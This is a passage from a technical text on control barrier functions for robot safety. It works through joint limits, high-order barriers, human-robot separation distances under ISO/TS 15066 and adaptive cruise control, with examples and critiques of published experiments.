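Here c(q) is the position margin, the second term is the arm's kinetic energy, M(q) describes how its inertia depends on posture, and k is a positive constant. For one joint with inertia m and c = q_max − q, dividing by k gives the braking-distance function with a = k/m, so k acts as the braking torque. Shaw Cortez and colleagues' filter shifts gradually from the nominal command to a backup command as h falls towards zero, rather than solving a quadratic program. The backup command cancels gravity and pushes the arm back with a strength set by k.

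The researchers tested this on a six-joint HEBI arm at 500 commands per second. The arm's tool had to stay in an ellipsoid extending 75 cm from its centre horizontally and 45 cm vertically. The requested path left the ellipsoid, but with the filter, h stayed at or above zero except for a brief dip, which they attribute to noise and sampling. The filter then pushed the arm back into the set. They leave torque limits to future work, so for now the designer has to check that the motors can deliver the backup torque.

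### The high-order barrier

A high-order barrier keeps the simple margin h = q_max − q and applies the barrier condition twice. It starts with an auxiliary function:

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h = α₁(q_max − q) − v.

If ψ is never negative, h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. Since ψ contains the speed, its derivative contains the command, and the filter can enforce a barrier condition on ψ itself:

dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ.

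Inserting dψ/dt = −α₁v − u and solving for u gives

u ≤ α₁α₂(q_max − q) − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The proof applies the ordinary barrier result twice. If a joint starts with ψ ≥ 0, ψ stays non-negative, so h always satisfies its own barrier condition. Therefore, if h also starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. Xiao and Belta prove this for any relative degree and allow other increasing functions in place of the constants α₁ and α₂. Nguyen and Sreenath had introduced the version with constants in 2016 as the exponential barrier function.

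With α₁ = α₂ = 5 per second, 0.2 rad left and a speed of 0.5 rad/s, the largest allowed acceleration is 25 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.5 = 0 rad/s², so the joint may coast or brake but not speed up. If it coasts for 0.1 seconds, 0.15 rad remain and it must then brake at 1.25 rad/s² or more. The following table compares the two remedies at this speed, with a = 5 rad/s² and α = 5 per second for the braking-distance set.

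| Angle left (rad) | Highest acceleration, high-order barrier (rad/s²) | Highest acceleration, braking-distance set (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 0.15 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.05 | outside the guaranteed set | −3.75 |
| 0.025 | outside the guaranteed set | −5 |

The guarantee covers only states in which both h and ψ are non-negative, so the speed may be at most α₁ times the remaining angle. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulated a start outside those states. An object moved towards a wall at 25 m/s, starting 4 m from the wall and 2 m from the desired stopping line. With α₁ = 4.5 per second, the guarantee applied only up to 9 m/s at that distance. The object hit the wall because the high-order condition did not require enough braking from that state. A stronger actuator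 would not have helped, since the simulation put no limit on acceleration.

The high-order barrier can also require more braking than a real motor can deliver. The required braking is greatest on the edge of the barrier's set, where ψ = 0 and the formula simplifies to u ≤ −α₁v. With α₁ = 5, the joint must brake at 5 rad/s² or more when moving at 1 rad/s, and at 10 rad/s² or more when moving at 2 rad/s. A joint that can brake at only 5 rad/s² therefore has no acceptable command at 2 rad/s with 0.4 rad left, even though it could still stop in exactly that distance.

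The high-order barrier therefore doesn't automatically respect actuator limits, but a designer can choose α₁ so that it does. To respect the acceleration limit a, it is enough to enforce a top speed v_max and keep α₁ at or below a/v_max. For a = 5 rad/s² and v_max = 2 rad/s, α₁ can be at most 2.5 per second. With α₁ at that value, the joint must stay at least 0.8 rad from its position limit at top speed, which is twice its braking distance. At 0.5 rad/s it must stay at least 0.2 rad away, which is eight times its braking distance.

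Xiao and Belta propose a similar adjustment in general form. They multiply the functions α₁ and α₂ by positive factors, called penalties, and make these small enough that the actuators can meet the condition within their limits. They note that the initial state must still lie in the resulting set. For example, a joint with 0.2 rad left and a speed of 0.6 rad/s satisfies ψ ≥ 0 for α₁ = 5 but not for α₁ = 2.5, although it needs only 0.036 rad to brake. Xiao and Belta prefer penalties to the braking distance because using the braking distance adds a complex constraint and may require approximation for nonlinear machines. These objections matter little for a single joint with a known minimum braking rate, but more for a whole arm.

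The two remedies are closely related. Replacing the linear term α₁h with √(2ah) turns the condition ψ ≥ 0 into v ≤ √(2a(q_max − q)), which describes the braking-distance set. The theorem on high-order barriers doesn't cover this choice because it requires differentiable functions, and the slope of the square root is infinite at zero.

### Experiments on arms

The hardware experiments below limit the position of the tool instead of the joint angles. The mathematics is nearly the same because the tool's position is a function of the joint angles and also has relative degree two. Morton and Pavone tested joint limits only in simulation, with a seven-joint Franka arm. Their program enforced all fourteen joint limits and could compute more than 3,000 torque commands per second with the full model of the arm.

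Rauscher and colleagues confined the tool of a seven-joint arm to a box of 13 × 27 × 15 cm, whose six faces each set a limit. The control loop ran 1,000 times a second, and the nominal controller made the arm yield like a spring when someone pushed it. The requested path went outside the box, and a person also pushed the tool towards the walls. The filter's calculated position stayed inside the box, and the measured position went outside by less than 1 mm.

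The researchers attribute these small violations to measurement noise and to a model that left out gravity and some of the forces from the arm's own motion. The filter treated the tool as a simple 10 kg mass and calculated a safe path for it. A conventional joint controller then moved the arm along that path. The proof therefore covers the calculated path, but the real tool's safety also depends on how accurately the arm follows it.

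In a second test, the tool had to avoid a moving sphere with a radius of 25 cm. It left its reference position only as far as necessary, so the effect on the task was small. Rauscher and colleagues used an older type of barrier function that grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Because this function is undefined outside the set, the filter cannot bring the arm back after a violation, a problem they leave for future work.

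A filter can hinder a task more when the task ends on the boundary itself. In *Prescribed-Time Safety Filter for a 7-DOF Robot Manipulator*, Bertino, Naseradinmousavi and Krstić (2023) had a seven-joint arm of the Baxter robot carry an object past a spherical obstacle and put it down on a table within six seconds. The sphere and the table surface were the two limits. With fixed decay rates, the object in theory never reaches the table, just as the carriage never reaches the end of its range.

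The researchers compared three filters:

- With low rates of 1.5 and 3 per second, the filter intervened gently after about one second, but the object was still about 1 cm above the table at the end.
- With high rates of 4 and 8 per second, the object reached the table. The filter intervened only after about two seconds and then much more abruptly. In simulation, the early jerk in the joints was about ten times that of the other two filters.
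- The prescribed-time filter raised both rates during the task, from 1.2 to 7.5 per second. It intervened as early and as gently as the low-rate filter and still let the object reach the table on time.

All three filters kept the arm clear of the sphere. The rising rates suit a task with a known end, but the guarantee covers only those six seconds. The torques stayed well below the motors' limits of 50 newton-metres in the first four joints and 15 in the others, so the experiment doesn't show how the filters behave when a motor reaches its limit.

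Because the filter does not look ahead, it can also prevent the arm from finishing its task. When Bertino and colleagues lowered the sphere by 67 mm in simulation, the arm stayed in the safe set but got stuck on the sphere and never reached its destination, although a clear path existed. The researchers therefore recommend such filters as an additional layer of safety, not as a replacement for path planning.

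Manufacturers of industrial arms often don't let users change the controller that sets the motor torques, so users who add a filter to an existing arm can only send that controller positions or speeds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Compensation for Safe Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems with Closed Architecture*, developed an add-on for this case and tested it on a PUMA 500 arm at 1,000 commands per second. They wrote the torque controller themselves but designed the add-on to work without information about its structure, so the test imitated a closed factory controller.

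The add-on uses a crude model of the arm and a high-order barrier with both rates set to 10 per second. It estimates everything the model leaves out, including gravity, friction and the unknown controller, as a single disturbance. It can also subtract an allowance for the error in that estimate. The researchers had the tool follow a path that crossed a virtual wall, with loads of 1, 1.5 and 2 kg.

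| Filter | Smallest distance to the wall with the three loads |
|---|---|
| Crude model only | 5.9 mm |
| With disturbance estimate | −0.366 mm (past the wall) |
| With estimate and error allowance | 26.1 mm |

The crude model's apparent success here depended on how the unmodelled forces happened to act. When the researchers applied a constant 6 volts to the waist motor to push the tool towards the wall, the tool crossed it with the crude filter but not with the compensated one. The same happened with a horizontal boundary below the tool, where gravity pulled the arm towards the boundary.

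The error allowance prevented the small violation but reduced the usable space by about 26 mm. A competing observer-based filter reduced it by 56.8 mm. Zhang and colleagues derived the allowance from the fastest change in the disturbance estimate during their experiments, so a sudden load that changes faster than this would invalidate the guarantee. The section on the heavy truck covers the general theory of disturbances.

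### When several limits conflict

The two limits of a single joint cannot conflict as long as the motor is strong enough. Under the high-order barrier, the upper limit requires u to stay below one value and the lower limit requires it to stay above another. The first value always exceeds the second by α₁α₂(q_max − q_min), whatever the speed. For a range of 2 rad and rates α₁ and α₂ of 5 per second, the filter can choose u from an interval 50 rad/s² wide.

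*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends this result to upper and lower limits on several quantities, provided that the command acts on each quantity in an independent direction. The angles of a seven-joint arm meet this condition, so its fourteen joint limits do not conflict. But the joints use up all seven independent directions, so if the designer adds a limit on the tool, the proof no longer applies to the whole set of limits.

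Actuator limits can make it impossible to satisfy two safety conditions together, even when each is easy to satisfy alone. Suppose the accelerations u₁ and u₂ of two joints must lie between −5 and 5 rad/s². One safety limit requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ −6, which the command (−3, −3) satisfies. Another requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −6, which (3, −3) satisfies. Adding the two inequalities gives 2u₂ ≤ −12, or u₂ ≤ −6, which the second motor cannot deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution.

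Rauscher and colleagues assume that some state satisfies all the limits and conclude that, in a controllable system, some command also satisfies them. The example shows that this conclusion does not follow when the motors have limits. They also warn that the program gives no solution if constraints contradict each other or if the arm can no longer move its tool in some direction.

Bertino and colleagues give a more explicit proof. They construct a command that brakes every joint in proportion to its speed, with a correction for the arm's geometry, and show that it satisfies all their conditions at once. The proof requires each h to be a convex function of the tool's position and the arm to avoid postures in which the tool cannot move in every direction. But it does not limit the braking, so a fast arm may need more torque than its motors can produce.

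A common practical answer is to relax the conditions. Morton and Pavone add a slack variable t ≥ 0 to each one, so that dh/dt has to satisfy only

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − t,

and they add a large penalty on t to the cost. The program then has a solution even when the safety conditions conflict. In their simulation, a person steered the Franka arm towards its limits while the filter enforced 168 at once, and the arm violated none of them. The filter ran almost 1,900 times a second with the full model.

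Relaxation keeps the filter running but removes the guarantee, as Morton and Pavone acknowledge. When limits conflict, the penalties determine which one the arm violates. For example, if one condition requires u ≤ −3 and another requires u ≥ −1, no u satisfies both. If the designer gives the joint's end stop and a preferred working area the same penalty, the arm could violate either one.

Another approach is to avoid states in which a conflict would arise. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, calculate a number that is positive when the actuators can satisfy all conditions together and negative when they cannot. Their controller predicts this number one time step ahead for nine candidate commands. It picks the candidate closest to the requested command among those that keep the number at or above a chosen minimum.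 If none do, it picks the candidate with the highest predicted number. It then solves the usual quadratic program.

In simulations of drone groups from 20 pairs of matching starting conditions, one controller completed a demanding task by intervening before the ordinary filter's optimization program ran out of solutions. In an easy task, it left the ordinary filter's commands unchanged. But a robot arm may need a longer warning. A joint moving at 1 rad/s and braking at 5 rad/s² takes 0.2 seconds to stop, which is 200 steps of a controller that runs 1,000 times a second. A prediction one step ahead does not show whether a conflict will arise later in the stop.

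Moon and colleagues address a different failure, in which the machine has already left its desired safe set. They define two layers, a desired limit and a failsafe limit further out, and scale h so that it is 0 at the first and −1 at the second. For relative degree two, their condition is

d²h/dt² + 2ζω dh/dt + ω² h/(1 + h) ≥ 0,

where ω and ζ are positive constants that set how fast and how smoothly the machine returns. The last term acts like a spring that stiffens beyond the desired limit. As h approaches −1, the denominator approaches zero and the force that the condition requires grows without bound. Moon and colleagues prove that a machine starting between the two limits never reaches the failsafe limit, however fast it is moving.

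In their simulations, this design stopped the object that had hit the wall at 25 m/s under the ordinary high-order barrier. It also stopped an object that started at the same speed only 1 m from the wall. Peak accelerations ranged from 200 to 5,500 m/s², or roughly 20 to 560 times gravity. Even a perfectly timed stop from 25 m/s within 1 m requires more than 300 m/s².

The proof depends on unlimited acceleration, which no arm has. It also covers only a single limit with two layers, so it does not resolve conflicts between several limits. The required force rises steeply near the failsafe limit, which may itself cause a conflict with the motor's own limit. If a joint is 0.05 rad from its end stop and moving towards it at 1 rad/s, the filter must brake it at 10 rad/s² or more to stop it in time. If the motor can brake at only 5 rad/s², the filter needed to start braking at least 0.05 rad earlier.

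## A robot arm that keeps its distance from a person

When a robot shares its workspace with a person, the edge of its permitted range moves with the person, unlike a joint's end stop or a safety plane, which stays where the installer puts it. No command to the robot can keep the person from walking closer, so the usual rule requires the robot to come to a stop before the person can reach it, rather than to keep a permanent gap.

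Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the gap between the arm and the person, and the robot slows down or stops when the gap becomes too small for its current speed. The method is one of four in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification. The others are keeping the arm at a monitored standstill while a person is in the shared space, guiding it by hand, and limiting its power and force so that contact does no harm. In 2025 ISO moved most of these requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for integrators, which now has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

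### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance S_p is the shortest permitted gap between any moving hazardous part of the robot system, including its tool and workpiece, and any person in the shared workspace. Nelson Shea, in *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, gives the formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is the distance the person covers until the robot has stopped. If nothing measures the person's speed, the installer assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, use 2.0 m/s for gaps below half a metre.
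- S_r is the distance the robot covers while the sensor and controller react, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. For light beams, the standard ISO 13855 sets C = 8(d − 14), where d is the sensor's detection capability and both are in millimetres. A sensor with d = 30 mm needs an allowance of 128 mm.
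- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* writes the first three terms as speeds and times. With v_h and v_r for the speeds of person and robot towards each other, T_r for the reaction time and T_s for the stopping time, the formula becomes

S_p = (v_h + v_r)T_r + (v_h + v_r/2)T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

As in the joint's braking distance, the robot's speed counts only half during the stop. If S is the current gap, the safety margin is

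h = S − S_p.

This is the joint's margin h − d with the person's travel added. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a distance rule for self-driving cars, has a similar structure. Since S_p grows with the robot's speed, the robot can raise h by slowing down even while the person comes closer.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a robot's tool moves towards a person at 1 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The system reacts in 0.15 seconds and the tool brakes at 2.5 m/s², so braking takes 0.4 seconds. A single allowance of 0.25 m covers intrusion and measurement errors.

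| Term | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowance | | 0.25 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.48 |

At a gap of 2 m, h is 0.52 m and the robot may continue. At 1.2 m, h is −0.28 m, so the robot should already have slowed down. The distance the person travels before the robot stops makes up about 60% of the required gap. Slowing the robot reduces that distance too, because the robot stops sooner.

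The condition S ≥ S_p can also serve as a speed limit, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). With a for the braking rate and C for the whole allowance, solving S = S_p for the robot's speed gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

| Gap (m) | Highest speed towards the person (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 |
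| 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.49 | 0 |

Many factories use a coarser version. Some divide the space around the robot into three zones, and the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which zone the person is in, according to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). Others surround the robot with a light curtain and stop it when anyone crosses the beam, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The same paper describes research systems that calculate every position the person and the robot could reach while the robot is stopping. These systems let the robot work about 0.2 m from a person if a sensor continuously tracks the person's posture.

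### A barrier that predicts the smallest gap

The formula assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the robot until it has stopped. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) instead predicted the person's motion from their measured speed and acceleration. They tested this on a UR10e, a six-joint arm from Universal Robots, using the braking rate, reaction time and allowance from the example above.

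At each moment, their controller imagines an emergency stop. The arm continues at its present speed for the reaction time and then brakes steadily to a halt, while the person keeps their present acceleration. The controller calculates the smallest gap d_min that would occur during this stop, and the barrier function is

h = d_min − C.

The gap may be smallest at the end, but if the person is already backing away, it may be smallest when the two speeds match or right at the start. The controller therefore uses the signs of the relative speed to determine which of five moments can have the smallest gap, and calculates the gap at that moment with a closed-form expression.

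If the arm is again moving at 1 m/s, with a gap of 1.3 m, it covers 0.35 m during the 0.55 seconds it takes to stop. A person who approaches at 1.6 m/s but is slowing down at 2 m/s² covers 0.58 m in that time. The smallest gap is then 0.37 m and h is 0.12 m. The ordinary formula gives h = 1.3 − 1.48 = −0.18 m and limits the arm to 0.84 m/s. If the person is instead speeding up at 2 m/s², they cover 1.18 m, which leads to a predicted collision, and h drops to −0.48 m. The new barrier is therefore less strict than the ordinary formula when the person is slowing down and stricter when they are speeding up.

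The filter commands the acceleration of points on the arm. Because h includes the arm's speed, the ordinary barrier condition applies, with a decay rate of 9.65 per second in the tests. With the slowing person, the arm only needs to brake at about 0.4 m/s². The filter imposes one barrier condition for each relevant pair of points, one on the person and one on the arm.

Parma and colleagues built two controllers around this barrier. Method I is a standard filter adapted from earlier work on force-limited contact. It also enforces the arm's joint limits, and it may push the arm in any direction, even if that takes it far from its planned path.

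Method II adds a second command, which sets how fast the arm progresses along its path, so the optimisation can slow the task down instead of making the arm swerve. The optimisation also penalises deviations from the path and confines each joint to a band around its planned angle. The published band is puzzlingly wide, at 4.43 radians (about 254°) for the first two joints and two to four times that for the others, which would hardly restrict an arm. Unless the unit is a misprint, the arm must stay near its path mainly because of the penalties.

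If no command satisfies all the conditions, Method II brakes as hard as the motors allow and pauses the task. If the solver misses its 2-millisecond deadline, the controller repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about twice every 1,000 seconds.

### Time lost and separation kept

As a baseline, the researchers used an industrial type of speed monitor that keeps the arm exactly on its path and applies the v_max formula with a fixed human speed of 1.6 m/s. All three controllers repeated the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds, with the same recording of a person's movements.

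| | Method I | Method II | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 994 | 789 | 41 |
| Average time per lap (s) | 15 | 19 | 366 |
| Waypoints reached | 62.91% | 92.91% | 100% |
| Average pace, as a fraction of the planned pace | not applicable | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, so many of those laps would not have been useful work. It also swung into the person's working area. Method II ran about a fifth slower than planned, but it deviated from the path by an average of 1.4 cm, compared with 3.8 cm for Method I. On the real arm, the average deviation was 1.1 cm for Method II and 2.3 cm for Method I.

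The comparison with the baseline is less clear. Method II completed 19 times as many laps, but its average pace was only about five times as high, and the paper does not explain the difference. The new controllers also measure the person's motion and may leave the path, while the baseline does neither. Testing a speed monitor that used measured speeds would have shown how much of the gain comes from the barrier itself.

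Parma and colleagues give less evidence on safety than on productivity. They report neither the smallest gap in any trial nor how often a controller violated its limit. They show h for part of a test on the real arm with a live person, and it falls below zero several times. During some of these intervals the arm was already retreating. During others it was braking or turning away but still moving towards the person, which the researchers call potentially hazardous.

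A negative h means that the predicted gap is below 0.25 m, so the actual gap may have been larger. But the safe set was not forward invariant in this test. The researchers say the person moved too quickly for the arm to reverse in time, and they suggest a larger C. Also, because h depends on the person's acceleration, it jumps when that acceleration changes suddenly, and no command to the arm can prevent the jump.

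Earlier experiments on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, came with a more modest claim. Merckaert, Convens and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Motion Control of Robotic Manipulators for Safe Human-Robot Coexistence*, left the motor controller unchanged and filtered the target position it received. Their filter, an explicit reference governor, moves the target q_v according to

dq_v/dt = ρΔ,

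where ρ points towards the goal and around obstacles, and Δ measures how much margin remains along the arm's predicted motion. As Δ shrinks, the target slows down. At zero it stops, and the arm settles there. The method needs no optimisation program, and it represents human limbs as simple shapes such as spheres and cylinders.

In one trial, a person put their arm between the robot and its goal. The robot moved away and returned once the path was clear. Merckaert and colleagues guarantee that the robot avoids stationary obstacles, but not moving people. It avoids a collision with a person if it can and halts otherwise. Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on the real arm supports only a weaker claim, like the one Merckaert and colleagues make about people.

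### Human speed, delay and detection

Guaranteeing separation requires an upper bound on the person's approach speed. The conventional figure of 1.6 m/s is for walking, but some people run. If someone approaches at 3 m/s, the required gap in the example rises from 1.48 to 2.25 m, and an arm set up for 1.6 m/s would still be moving when the person reached it.

Measuring the person's speed makes the robot more productive but can weaken the guarantee. If a person stands still 1 m away, their measured speed is zero, and the formula allows the arm to approach at almost 1.6 m/s instead of 0.56 m/s. If the person then lunged forward at 3 m/s², the arm would hit them after about half a second while still moving at 0.75 m/s, even if it reacted and braked as planned. Measuring acceleration does not help at first, because it is zero until the lunge begins. In the UR10e study, "worst case" refers to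 the robot's stop, not to what the person might do. The researchers rely on C and on 500 new predictions per second to make up for this.

During any delay, the gap shrinks at the combined speed of the person and robot, so estimates of the required gap vary widely. For a KUKA arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.43 seconds, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates 0.85 m for the person's travel alone. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m for a UR10e, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. But that figure assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which covers two cycles of the robot's controller and leaves no time for a sensor to detect the person. It also assumes that a tool moving at 5 m/s stops in 100 milliseconds and 50 mm, although steady braking from that speed in that time would take 250 mm.

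Cameras add much longer delays. Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of image-recognition programs with a depth camera and a KUKA arm. They had the robot's controller flash a light bulb and measured the time from the flash until the robot had slowed down. The arm also tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it.

| What the program finds | Longest delay (ms) | Person's travel in that time (m) | Depth error (m) | Average work cycle (s) |
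|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box around the body | 370 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 24.8 |
| The outline of the body | 559 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 25.6 |
| Joints of the body | 305 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 22.8 |
| Separate body parts | 812 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 22.8 |

The cycle took 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner and 35.1 seconds with no sensor and the arm always moving slowly. The slowest program was among the best because it located people more accurately. The trial involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device. A guarantee needs a limit that the delay never exceeds, but they measured each delay for five minutes, and a longer one may occur in a working day.

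The sensor also has to detect the person. One of the programs in this study did not find the person in some postures. The filter calculates h only for people the sensor reports, so it passes every command when the sensor reports nobody. ISO/TS 15066 requires a protective stop after any detected failure in the safety-related control system, and a deliberate restart with the operator outside the shared space. A camera that works normally but overlooks someone does not trigger this stop, because the system detects no failure.

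One remedy is to add a second sensor that works on a different principle. In the UR10e study, a camera tracked 18 points on the person's body while a radar sensor checked their position. A technical specification for vision-based protective devices appeared in 2022, and according to Parma and colleagues, manufacturers have since begun selling certified systems that track people in real time.

### When a person walks into a stationary robot

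The separation rule doesn't apply to a robot that is standing still, because the definition of S_p covers only moving hazardous parts. According to the specification's table for the monitored standstill, which Nelson Shea reproduces, a robot moving in the shared space must make a protective stop if a person enters. If the robot is at a monitored standstill, the person may enter and load parts directly into its gripper. The motors keep their power, as in a category 2 stop, and the safety system triggers a protective stop if the robot moves. Once the person has left, the robot may resume without a further command.

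A person who walks into the stationary arm therefore causes no violation. Merckaert and colleagues consider such a collision acceptable because it transfers relatively little energy.

The rule can be satisfied only because of this exception. At zero speed, the formula in the example still requires 0.49 m, because the person can walk 0.24 m during the reaction time. With a person 0.1 m from a stationary arm, h is −0.39 m. If the safe set contained only states with h ≥ 0, a person could force the robot out of it at any time. In effect, the standard adds every state in which the robot is at rest to the safe set. A robot that starts to brake while h ≥ 0 therefore reaches a permitted state, as long as the person does not exceed the assumed speed and the sensor and brakes work as specified.

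According to Nelson Shea's summary, a robot should make a protective stop when a person is closer than the separation distance. The arm in the UR10e study instead backed away from the person. Backing away may prevent a contact that stopping would not, but the moving arm could hit a second person or a fixture behind it.

Stopping the arm also leaves some hazards in place. ISO/TS 15066 requires the integrator to assess sharp edges, hot materials and the tool itself for each application. A stationary arm holding a hot casting at head height satisfies the separation rule, but the integrator has to protect people from the casting by other means.

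## Adaptive cruise control with a minimum time gap

Like a robot arm near a person, a following car controls only its own motion, but the gap depends on both cars. Adaptive cruise control is a driver-assistance system that holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car when a slower vehicle is ahead. It became the best-known example of a control barrier function because Ames and colleagues used it in 2014 to introduce the relaxed barrier condition. In their longer 2016 paper, they also let the leading car brake. The example is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how an obvious choice of the barrier function h can fail when braking force is limited.

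### The model and the headway rule

The state consists of the follower's speed v, the leader's speed v_l and the gap D between them. The model treats both cars as points on a straight road:

dv/dt = (F − F_r)/M

dv_l/dt = a_L

dD/dt = v_l − v

F is the force at the follower's wheels, M is the follower's mass, and F_r is the resistance from air and road, which grows with speed. The follower has no influence on the leader's acceleration a_L. In the 2014 paper a_L was zero, and in the 2016 paper it could take any value between a braking limit and an acceleration limit. At 22 m/s, the resistance on the simulated 1,650 kg car is 231 newtons, which causes a deceleration of only 0.14 m/s². The calculations below therefore leave out resistance and use the follower's acceleration u as the command.

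The safety rule is a driver's rule of thumb called "half the speedometer". The gap in metres must be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, so a car at 100 km/h stays 50 m behind. With the speed in metres per second, the rule becomes

D ≥ 1.8v,

which is a time headway of 1.8 seconds. The margin is

h = D − 1.8v.

At 22 m/s (about 79 km/h) the required gap is 39.6 m. A rule about the distance alone would have relative degree two, like the position limit of a robot joint. Because this h contains the speed, the command appears after one differentiation:

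dh/dt = v_l − v − 1.8u.

The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh then gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ (v_l − v + αh)/1.8.

The limit is high when the margin is large or the leader is pulling away. When the follower closes in with little margin left, the limit becomes negative and the follower must brake.

### A goal that may give way and a rule that may not

The driver's set speed v_d is the second requirement, and it often conflicts with the first. Ames and colleagues measure the distance from this goal with V = (v − v_d)². They require V to shrink at a rate of at least cV, where c is a positive constant. A function of this kind, which some command can always reduce, is a control Lyapunov function. The program combines the two requirements:

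minimise u² + pδ²

subject to

dV/dt ≤ −cV + δ

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The relaxation δ lets the car miss the speed goal, with a penalty weighted by p, but the headway condition has no relaxation term. If the driver sets a speed of 22 m/s and the leader holds a steady 10 m/s, the follower settles at 10 m/s, 18 m behind. δ stays nonzero for as long as the leader keeps the follower below its set speed. The original papers write the headway condition with a different barrier function, but the structure is the same.

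The constants determine how hard the controller drives the car toward its set speed. With the 2016 values of c = 10 and p = 100, a car at 18 m/s with a set speed of 22 m/s would accelerate at almost 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity, if nothing limited the force. The 2014 paper gives a weight of 0.00001, with which the car would hardly accelerate. The car in the paper's simulation accelerated hard, so this is probably a misprint for 100,000, the value in a later paper on model cars.

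This program merges the nominal controller and the safety filter, because a single optimisation pursues the speed goal and enforces the headway. In the pure filter form, which Ames and colleagues gave in their 2019 overview, a separate cruise controller requests an acceleration u_nom. For a car with a single command, the closest safe acceleration is simply the smaller of two numbers:

u = min(u_nom, (v_l − v + αh)/1.8).

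The merged program gives the same result as the filter if u_nom is the acceleration the program would choose without the headway condition. This is because its objective has a single minimum and the condition only sets an upper limit on acceleration. For machines with several commands, the two forms can give different results.

MathWorks' *Enforce Barrier Certificate Constraints for Adaptive Cruise Control* uses the pure form with the margin h = D − 1.5v − 10. The constant 10 m keeps the cars apart at standstill, where the rule D ≥ 1.8v would let them touch. In the simulation, the follower starts at 20 m/s, 42 m behind a leader at 25 m/s, so the initial margin is 2 m. The follower's set speed is 30 m/s. MathWorks reports that the margin stays non-negative for all 80 seconds.

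### When the brakes are too weak

Suppose the follower drives at its set speed of 22 m/s and comes up behind a leader at 10 m/s. The gap is 45 m and α is 1 per second. The margin is 45 − 39.6 = 5.4 m, so the car is inside the safe set. The cruise controller requests no change in speed, but the filter allows at most

u = (10 − 22 + 5.4)/1.8 ≈ −3.7 m/s².

A car with good tyres on a dry road can brake this hard, but Ames and colleagues limit acceleration and braking to a quarter of gravity, or 2.45 m/s², for passenger comfort. No command satisfies both the headway condition and the comfort limit, so the program has no solution.

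A larger α would only hide the problem. With α = 1.5, the filter would require 2.2 m/s² of braking, which the comfort limit allows. But even if the car braked at its limit from this moment, it would break the headway rule 0.8 seconds later, and the margin would fall to −6.3 m before recovering. If the leader kept its speed, the cars would still be 15.6 m apart at the closest point. If the leader instead braked at 0.25 g, they would collide after 3.75 seconds at a closing speed of 12 m/s.

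On the boundary of the set D ≥ 1.8v, the condition requires braking at (v − v_l)/1.8, so the comfort limit suffices only if the follower is at most 4.4 m/s faster than the leader. The set therefore contains states from which no permitted command can keep the car inside it, and h is not a valid control barrier function for this car.

### The set that remains when both cars brake

In 2014 Ames and colleagues repaired the set for a leader at constant speed. A follower that brakes at the rate a needs (v − v_l)/a seconds to match the leader's speed, and loses (v − v_l)²/(2a) metres of the gap in that time. They added this loss to the headway:

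D ≥ 1.8v + (v − v_l)²/(2a).

In the example, this raises the required gap from 39.6 to 69 m, although 51.3 m would be enough. The formula overestimates the gap because it still requires the headway for 22 m/s after the car has slowed to 10 m/s.

A real leader can also brake. For the 2016 version, Ames and colleagues assumed that the leader brakes at its limit a_l and the follower responds with full braking at a. The leader travels v_l²/(2a_l) before it stops and the follower travels v²/(2a), so the gap shrinks by the difference. With both limits at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the leader travels 20.4 m and the follower travels 98.7 m, so the gap shrinks by 78.3 m.

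The headway rule must also hold throughout the stop. Consider the last part of it, when the leader has stopped and the follower is still moving at a speed w. The gap at that moment is the final gap plus the follower's remaining braking distance, w²/(2a), and it has to be at least 1.8w. The final gap must therefore be at least 1.8w − w²/(2a) for every w. This expression is largest at w = 1.8a, where it equals 1.62a. The exact requirement is

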